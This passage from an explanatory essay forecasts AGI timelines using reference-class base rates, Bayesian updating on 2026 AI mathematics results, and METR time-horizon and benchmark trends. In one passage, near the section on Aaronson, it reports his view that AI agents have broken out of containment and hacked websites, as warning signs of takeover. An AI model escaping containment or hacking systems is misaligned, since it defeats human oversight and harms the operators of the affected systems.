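| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a research field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | At least 0.3%; 2.6%; 7.8% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | At most 4.8% |
| Other ambitious technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | At most 1/100 | At most 5.6% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

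He gives most weight to ambitious research goals, where the record is encouraging but includes only successes. In 1930 physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force, and 15 years later they had built an atomic bomb. Nobody had made a sustained, controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine before 1900, and by 1969 people had walked on the Moon. His list has 11 such achievements, with a median completion time of 75 years. It leaves out projects that are still unfinished after two centuries, which is why his cautious estimate is so much lower than his optimistic one.

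Technologies that transformed society are much rarer. Davidson counts two, the ones behind the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two in 10,000 years is a rate of 1 in 5,000 a year. But technology advances far faster now than it did in the Bronze Age. If the chance of a transformation in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress, the rate for 1957 is between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40. So the same two events can give rates more than 100 times apart, depending on whether one counts years or progress. Davidson treats the rate as an upper limit, because AGI is only one of the technologies that might cause the next transformation. A forecaster who adds electricity and computers to the list doubles the rate, but should then expect AGI to change society less.

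Economists can look at the same history as a series of changes in the growth rate, but their forecast will depend on how far back they go. Davidson mentions several models, fitted to very long records of world output, that predict much faster growth during this century. If AGI could plausibly cause such a jump, that is a reason to raise its probability. But American output per person has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, through several waves of new technology, and someone who extends that record will expect no jump.

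The class of technologies that researchers are currently pursuing serves as a check on the method. Suppose ten of these technologies are potentially transformative. If the argument for AGI also gave each of the others a good chance of arriving soon, it would predict far more upheaval than there has been in the past. Mathematical conjectures have the best data of the four classes, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI, and Davidson gives this class the least weight.

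His reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation and a trip to the Moon. Only the Moon trip has happened. He thinks AGI has better prospects than most ancient ambitions, because a serious research field is working on it, most experts think it feasible, and human brains show that general intelligence is possible. These are sensible reasons, but they are facts about AI in particular, and choosing a reference class always involves some of this inside view.

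### The record of failed predictions

Sceptics often point to another class, past predictions of human-level AI. Hans Moravec predicted it for 2010, and it did not arrive. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 people who worked in AI and computer science. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), fewer than a third of them expected human-level AI by 1992, and the median answer was 2022, so at least half of them gave dates that were too early.

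Every prediction of AGI whose date has passed was wrong, but that will still be true on the day before AGI arrives, if it ever does. This record therefore mostly shows that AGI doesn't exist yet, and a forecaster who has already put 70 failed trials into the formula shouldn't count that fact again.

The sizes of the errors would be more useful, but nobody can measure them yet. Michie's median respondent, who forecast 50 years, will have been only eight years out if AGI arrives in 2030, but far too optimistic if it arrives in 2100. Either way, as AI Impacts notes, a median of 50 years doesn't fit the common belief that early predictions were all shockingly optimistic.

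There are still good reasons to discount enthusiasts' forecasts. People who think AGI is achievable are more likely to work on it, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. AI Impacts expects both effects to bias AGI researchers towards early dates, although these researchers also have the most relevant expertise.

### How far to trust a base rate

Starting from a base rate protects a forecaster from hype, because the rate doesn't change when a company announces that AGI is near. It also protects against detailed stories about how AI will become AGI, which can feel more convincing with every added step even though each step is another thing that could go wrong. A forecaster who starts at 3% and ends at 60% has to say what evidence justified the increase.

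This protection depends on how closely the reference class resembles AGI, though, and few things resemble it closely. Davidson calls all his arguments from reference classes "fairly weak", and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three in either direction. Varying *f* by that factor around 1/300, from 1/900 to 1/100, gives a chance of AGI in the next ten years of 1.0% to 5.6%. That range is wide in relative terms, but all of it is low. A forecaster who uses yearly trials can't get a better-than-even chance of AGI by 2036 from these classes.

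A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argued that there is no clear-cut "first trial" of AGI, let alone one whose chance of success tells us anything about later trials, and called the resulting prior "useless". Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because so much else had to come first. But Davidson also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. When he gave these models the same chance of success within 100 years as his main model, their yearly chances were within a factor of two of the main model's after about 50 years.

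This reply works only for someone who has no idea how many steps are left. Under Laplace's rule, the chance in 2020 of AGI by 2036 was 20% if one problem remained, but 0.8% if three independent problems remained. Knowing what remains to be done can therefore matter far more than the choice of *f*.

The most serious objection is that a base rate ignores measured progress. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his forecasts for the next few years too high, because AI was then so far from AGI. Now that AI often finishes programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, the same omission more plausibly makes such forecasts too low. He accepts that a base rate is little use when there is a reliable measure of how much of the work is done. For example, knowing how often ambitious projects succeed would be little help in forecasting the number of transistors on a chip.

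AGI has no agreed measure of that kind. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts points out that this implies a total of 200 years or more if the pace never changes. A larger survey in 2016 asked similar questions and did not seem to find such long timelines. Guesses about how much of the progress to AGI is complete can be as unreliable as a choice of reference class.

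Davidson intended his result as a starting point, to be combined with evidence about AI itself. His 4.6% probability of AGI by 2036 is odds of about 1 to 21, so evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 21 would raise it to even odds. Five independent observations that each doubled the odds would be more than enough. Superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, which is a reason not to give such evidence too little weight.

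## What an AI milestone reveals about general ability

On November 20, 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. How far this should raise Davidson's base rate for AGI by 2036 depends on whether an AI without general ability could have done the same. Because the problem is the most famous in mathematics, the proof might seem to supply most of the evidence needed to reach even odds.

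### Two explanations for one success

When AI does something that people thought only a general intelligence could do, its general ability may be rising, or the task may require less general ability than people thought. A success makes both explanations more likely.

Take an invented forecaster who gives a 20% chance that AI is becoming generally able, meaning that its skill at most kinds of cognitive work is rising together. If it is, she thinks AI has a 60% chance of solving a certain famous problem this year. She is fairly sure that the problem takes general ability, in which case a narrower AI would have only a 2% chance. But she allows a 30% chance that she is wrong about the problem, and then a narrower AI would have a 50% chance. Her views describe 1,000 possible worlds:

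| Kind of world | Number | AI solves the problem in |
|---|---|---|
| AI is becoming generally able | 200 | 120 |
| AI is narrower, and the problem takes general ability | 560 | 11 |
| AI is narrower, and the problem doesn't take general ability | 240 | 120 |

In 120 of the 251 worlds where AI solves the problem, it is becoming generally able, so a success raises her probability of that from 20% to 48%. If she had been certain that the problem required general ability, the likelihood ratio would have been 30 and her probability would have risen to 88%. Her modest doubt that the problem requires it reduces the ratio to less than 4.

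Her AGI forecast moves less. Suppose she gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance if AI is becoming generally able and a 10% chance if it isn't. The success then raises her forecast from 18% to 29%.

### Chess and Go

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be a general intelligence, which might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, judged them by rules that chess experts had helped tune, and could do nothing else. Winning at chess required much less than Hofstadter had guessed, so the match provided almost no evidence about general ability.

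Go has too many possible moves for a computer to check them all. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, using neural networks that had learned from human games and then from playing against themselves. A successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. A method that masters three games is better evidence of general ability than one built for a single game. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson counts AlphaGo as the first sign of what came later. Still, every game of Go ends with a clear winner and a computer can easily play millions of them, whereas few jobs offer such clear results or so much practice.

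The machines won in different ways, but a forecaster who had read only the headlines would have treated the two victories as much the same.

### The mathematics of 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Six were still open at the start of September 2026. One of them asked whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow a smooth flow to develop a singularity, where some quantity becomes infinite. On September 8 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved that this can happen, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

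OpenAI had assigned all six problems to an unreleased model a week earlier. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Up to 10,000 agents worked at once for about 88 hours. AI then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson estimates the computing cost at $15 million or more.

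The next results were far cheaper. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the numbers:

- The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it got somewhere on roughly 9% of them.
- It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and solved special cases of another 27%.
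- Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372, or about 156. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the other proofs or checked ones and repaired 14.
- The average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT's Pro setting, very roughly $100 to $1,000.

Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the math results OpenAI posted came from a single prompt to a single agent. One of the exceptions made partial progress toward the Riemann hypothesis, and the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction".

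Six weeks later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released his proof of the full hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed that several proof-checking programs accepted it, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

Hardly anyone had expected this. In a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054, Todd reports. The experts on the LEAP panel had given a 60% chance of a Millennium solution by 2040. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

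An early success counts more against some of these forecasts than others. Someone who gave a 60% chance by 2040 could still have thought success in 2026 quite possible. Todd's forecast is easier to fault, because he gave only a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Anyone who expects AGI to take a long time because of that gap now has a specific reason to shorten their timeline.

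### Did mathematics take general ability?

Unlike Deep Blue, the systems behind these results weren't built for one task. Claude also writes software and drafts letters, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an "internal frontier model". The solutions also used the same ideas in distant fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and calls the solutions deeply creative.

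AI also improved at mathematics very quickly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply. In July 2025 models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved 16 months later.

People had long treated research mathematics as a sign of general intelligence. In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or connection between two areas. After the proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, wrote that people had named this result in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams traces some of the hypothesis's symbolic importance to Nick Bostrom's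 book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on it. Bostrom used it as an example of a harmless-sounding goal, not as a test of how close AI had come to general intelligence.

On the other hand, mathematics may be unusually well suited to AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, few domains test reasoning so clearly, because a computer can verify the answers. During training, a model can therefore attempt a problem thousands of times, and its developers can reward the attempts that pass the check.

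Failures also matter less when answers can be checked. OpenAI's model made no progress on more than 3,600 problems, but this wasted little except computing time. One success in eleven is remarkable for open problems in mathematics, but an accountant who got one set of books in eleven right would be useless unless someone could quickly tell which set it was.

This argument predates the event, so sceptics didn't invent it afterwards as an excuse. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host Dwarkesh Patel wrote that learning to do office work on a computer would be much harder for AI than learning mathematics and coding. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can see whether it did the job right, and there is far less data to learn from.

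People contributed to the famous proofs, too. The Navier–Stokes proof used an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof, beginning with an easier setting, and says that Claude supplied a key idea near the end. Alpöge also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", so Claude did more than routine calculation.

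Besides proving theorems, mathematicians decide which questions are worth asking and try to understand the answers. Nobody has read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

The 2026 results are much better evidence of general ability than Deep Blue's victory was, because general-purpose models produced them in many fields, often with little help. But mathematical results are relatively easy to check, so we would expect AI to do unusually well at mathematics whether or not it was getting better at everything else. A likelihood ratio of 3 or 4, like the invented forecaster's, is therefore easier to defend than one of 30. That single ratio should cover the September, October and November results together, because they have largely the same cause.

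### Where the two explanations disagree

A forecaster would now learn little from AI solving another Millennium Prize problem, since both explanations predict more success in mathematics. She would learn more from how AI performs at work where practice is slow and there are no known correct answers to check against.

Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they pick up context and learn from their mistakes. A language model could learn his taste during a session, but lost it when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then sending them away and handing written notes to the next student. In mid-2025 he rated models 5 out of 10 at simple tasks such as tidying transcripts, and still hired a person to do them.

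Models have improved a lot since then, so his rating is out of date. Replying to Patel's essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI was worse than people at judging its own work and needed more examples to learn from, but that both differences were a matter of degree and shrinking. He also thought that other weaknesses held AI back more in most useful work. At the time, AI couldn't match what a programmer does in three hours. It now often finishes tasks that would take a programmer a day or more, which suggests that he was right, at least about programming.

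**Robotics.** A robot practising in the real world can't make thousands of attempts a minute, and it may break something. Aaronson thinks a transformation by AI has already begun, but notes that he still unloads his own dishwasher. How much the lack of capable robots matters depends on the definition of AGI. It is direct evidence that high-level machine intelligence hasn't arrived, but only weak evidence about LEAP's AGI or TED-AI, which don't require physical work.

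**Open-ended judgement.** Williams suggests that AI might be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Skill at such planning is hard to measure because experts disagree about what a good plan is. Use is easier to measure. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than most forecasters had expected. But low use is poor evidence of low ability, because people can be slow to adopt a tool that works. Even in mathematics, only 6% of new papers in August 2026 credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, according to Epoch AI, and the Navier–Stokes proof came a few days later.

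### Aaronson's complaint

Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that warning signs would come before any AI takeover, and that the time to panic would be when they appeared. AI agents would break out of containment and hack websites together, and AI would solve major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Problems.

Aaronson thinks these things have now happened, and is angry at people who still dismiss them. He describes a "neverending shell game" in which someone says that of course AI can do the latest thing, denies ever having doubted it, and says they'll pay attention when AI does something else. His own test is to imagine sending the news of September 2026 back to 2006. He thinks his younger self would have agreed that it looked like the start of an AI "Singularity", and he won't let himself retract that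 judgment now.

The test guards well against hindsight because it shows how surprising the news would have been before anyone had time to explain it away. But the younger Aaronson would have known only the headlines, not how the AI did it or what it still couldn't do. A forecaster should use that information as well. Hofstadter was right to drop his view of chess once he saw how Deep Blue played.

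Changing one's mind about whether a task takes general intelligence is a reason to be less confident in similar judgments, though. Suppose a sceptic believed that Go, olympiad problems and Millennium problems each took general intelligence, and decided after each AI success that the task hadn't. Even if he was right to change his mind every time, his first judgments were all wrong. He therefore has little reason to trust his next claim of the same kind, that AGI must be far away because AI can't yet learn a job or run a project.

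### Writing it down first

Aaronson is relying on his memory of what his colleagues would have said. If they had written down their predictions, with probabilities, nobody would need to argue about them now. A useful commitment specifies an observation, a deadline, and the probability of the observation under each explanation. Bayes' rule then determines how much to revise the forecast.

Patel's essay provides two good candidates, because he named specific tasks and the dates by which he gives AI even odds of doing them. He chose 2028 for an AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, and 2032 for one that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. A co-author of *AI 2027* replied that he mostly agreed with Patel but gave even odds that AI will learn on the job by the end of 2028. Whether it can do so by then will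 be some evidence about which of them was right.

The invented forecaster, who is now at 48% that AI is becoming generally able, might commit herself like this. The probabilities are only examples.

| By the end of 2028, AI can | Chance if generally able | Chance if narrower | Her 48% becomes, if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week | 80% | 40% | 65% | 24% |
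| Work as a video editor for six months and come to know the client's taste as well as a human editor would | 50% | 5% | 90% | 33% |
| Control a robot that tidies a kitchen it has never seen, without help | 40% | 20% | 65% | 41% |

Success with the video editor is the strongest evidence of general ability, because a narrower AI would rarely manage it. The most informative failure would be at the taxes, which a generally able AI should probably have managed. She shouldn't multiply all three ratios together, because one advance could cause more than one of these successes.

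The wording of each test has to rule out a pass by a specialized system like Deep Blue. She could require a general-purpose model that nobody has trained specially for the test, and count every attempt, including the failures. She should also have someone else judge the result. If she decides in 2028 that one of the tests was too easy, she can say so, but she should then trust the other two less as well.

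## Extending trends in benchmarks, task length and computing power

A forecaster who sets a test for the end of 2028 has to wait two years for the result, but she can get evidence from a trend much sooner because each new model adds a data point. To turn a trend into a date for AGI, she has to decide what level would count as AGI and whether growth will continue at the same rate. AGI forecasters most often use the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate.

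### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out a certain type of file from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and greatly speeding up a tool for testing financial trades takes eight hours.

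METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the average (geometric mean) time of the people who succeeded, or a researcher's estimate where there were no usable times. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and a computer marked every attempt as a pass or a fail.

Models pass most of the short tasks and few of the long ones. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

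chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and METR chooses *h* and *β* to best fit the model's record. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The parameter *β* determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*), and Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

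A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. It succeeds about half the time at that length, but its odds vary from task to task. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always passed a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

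The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, which corresponds to a constant doubling time. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. The line fitted to all the models gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

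### From seven months to four

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the time-horizon estimates using 228 tasks. The doubling time people quote fell from seven months to about four, but the two figures cover different periods.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
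| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure didn't change. The drop to four months comes partly from leaving out the early models and partly from the new tasks. The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper although the models were the same.

METR published its latest update on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on a wider set of tasks, some much longer and more open-ended than before. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months.

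### Extrapolating to a month and a year

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. A month of full-time work is 167 hours. The number of doublings from one to the other is

log₂(167/12) = 3.8

This takes 27 months at the old rate of seven months per doubling and 15 months at the new rate of four. Reaching a work year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or 52 months at the old rate and 30 at the new one.

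These dates assume 50% success. At 80% success, Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of only about an hour, as Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted in the spring. Starting from there gives much later dates:

| Horizon required | Doublings from February 2026 | Date, doubling every 4 months | Date, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (80 hours) at 50% | 2.7 | January 2027 | September 2027 |
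| A month at 50% | 3.8 | May 2027 | May 2028 |
| A year at 50% | 7.4 | August 2028 | June 2030 |
| A month at 80% | 7.4 | August 2028 | June 2030 |
| A year at 80% | 11.0 | October 2029 | July 2032 |

If the threshold is completing month-long tasks with a 50% success rate, switching between the two growth rates moves the date by a year. Keeping the faster rate but requiring year-long tasks with an 80% success rate moves it by 29 months. So two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree by more than two years because they have different ideas of what AGI requires. When Kokotajlo cut the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder must handle from three years to one, he removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his four-month doubling time.

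Arguments for a low threshold start from how people organise long projects. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, since each step depends on the last. But a team can split a month's work, and almost has to split a year's. If most long projects are made up of shorter ones, AI agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could divide up much larger projects. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly into such tasks might itself take two months. It might still work for many software projects.

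A commenter on Todd's article used to expect something similar but has moved away from that view, arguing that a junior developer who gets good at tasks lasting several weeks isn't automatically as good as a senior one at guiding a huge project for years. This seems right about people, and it is a reason not to assume that the last few doublings will be easy.

METR's professionals came to each task with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer, so the threshold for matching experienced employees is higher. On some of METR's own programming jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio also holds for long tasks, AI would need another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings to match a month of an experienced employee's work, which would take 9 to 17 months at the faster rate.

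Some work also needs far better than 80% success. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) considers a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. The agent's 99% horizon would then be about one seventieth of its 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

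People fail at long tasks too, so *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead measures how long a task has to be before an AI does worse than a person. Once an AI's success rate falls no faster with task length than a person's does, the two curves may not cross until tasks are extremely long. The 444 billion minutes in the title is more than 800,000 years, which is a good reason to distrust the formula far outside the range of task lengths tested.

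### How exact are the horizons?

The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach one month in October 2027 starting from the low end, or in July 2026 starting from the high end. The interval is wide because the model passed many of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task might have changed an early estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

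In March, METR (2026) examined how much its own modelling choices mattered:

- Fixing a mistake in the curve fitting had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.
- Leaving out the tasks that anyone can read online lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7.
- Other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.
- Correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by roughly 30%, though METR couldn't rule out no change or a 60% cut.

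A model's estimated 50% horizon can also fall when its results improve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The failures on easy tasks had made the best-fitting curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length than the steeper curve fitted without them.

Errors like these affect the trend less than they affect the individual horizons. If the tasks are too easy, every model's horizon is too long, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the faster rate, horizons grow by that factor in about five months.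 The doubling time would be biased, however, if METR's best people worked on its hardest tasks. The longest tasks would then look shorter than they should, and growth would look slower than it was.

Doubling task length may not be equally hard for AI at every length, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models went from 4 minutes to 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, so some of their apparent speed in those years may be an artefact of how little difficulty rises in that range. Models then went from 40 minutes to 12 hours, or 4.2 doublings, in 14 months. The artefact can't explain this later growth, which works out to about 3.4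 months per doubling.

By May 2026 METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Longer tasks help, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that paying one programmer to attempt a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. For the longest tasks in the November update, human completion times are estimated rather than timed.

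### Benchmark scores and the ECI

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions that a model gets right, and that can't keep doubling. A common way to connect scores with ability is a logistic formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

*θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Each equal step in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount. If a step doubles the odds, a model that starts at 2% will score 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84%, 91% and 95%.

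Even when AI improves steadily, its benchmark scores can start very low, rise to an impressive level and then appear to stall. A rise from 2% to 4% changes the odds of success from 1:49 to 1:24, and a rise from 10% to 20% changes them from 1:9 to 1:4. Both rises slightly more than double the odds, so they are improvements of about the same size.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020, went through the whole curve. Lee reports scores of 32% for GPT-2, 44% for GPT-3, 86% for GPT-4 and 90% for GPT-4.1. Guessing earns 25%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the useful range is from 25% to about 93%. Rescaled to that range, the 4-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.5, not far below the 3.2 for the 12-point gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But a difference of a few points that close to the ceiling may be noise. Companies have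 stopped reporting MMLU scores. A forecaster who read the flat end of the curve as a plateau in AI would have been badly wrong.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. If the same models score lower on one benchmark than on another, the first must be harder. Chains of such comparisons put old and new models on one scale, even if no single benchmark was run on both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By the spring of 2026 the index combined 37 benchmarks, so it depends much less on any one of them. But the scale doesn't mark human level, so a forecaster who extends the trend to 170 still has to say what a model with that score could do.

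The measured trend depends on the choice of models as well as the choice of tests. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its Mythos model represented about six months of progress in two months. But outside estimates that converted the scores to Epoch's scale put Mythos roughly on the industry's trend. Todd suggests that Anthropic may have caught up after lagging behind, which would look like a sudden acceleration on a chart of only its own models.

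### A new trend, or noise?

A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, because it can bend to follow random variation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) therefore judged curves by how well they predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to some date and measured how far each was from the results of the next six months. Then it added another data point and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

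Epoch did this for the ECI, for the logarithm of METR's time horizon, for an index of mathematics benchmarks, and for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines predicted those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

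If the doubling time stays at seven months, a one-off jump worth two doublings brings every later date in a forecast forward by 14 months. Cutting the doubling time from seven months to four instead brings a date forward by three months for every doubling still to come, so it matters most for distant targets. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch could not settle on one growth rate.

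WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't concentrated their training on that kind of work. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. They are good evidence that AI improved faster at such work after 2024, but much weaker evidence about everything else.

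A single new model is weak evidence about whether the trend has changed again. Todd considered four explanations for Mythos's performance and thought luck and an unusually large training run were the most plausible. He also said that if Mythos really was ahead of trend, its 80% horizon should be around six hours. METR's figure was just over three hours, which was about twice the previous record but did not support the view that Mythos was ahead of trend.

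It is also hard to predict a slowdown from the curve alone, because growth that will eventually level off looks exponential in its early stages. METR points out that small differences in the data would then lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Tidy tasks and training for the test

Unlike most work, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and automatic scoring. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar pace on these and the less messy ones.

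If messy work lags the trend by a constant amount, a forecaster can keep the trend and move the forecast date later, but this doesn't work if the gap is growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is growing. Naam used ECI scores to estimate the 80% horizons of recent models, then compared them with data on the research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. His estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of 33 times would delay the date by about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

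Four months is a short time to measure a growth rate, and impossible tasks can easily lower an 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks that staff give an AI are impossible for anyone, the AI has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses this objection and others, including the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less, is well ahead. His comparison casts more doubt on how long the horizons are for real work than on whether they are growing.

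Other tests also found a gap. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and METR staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

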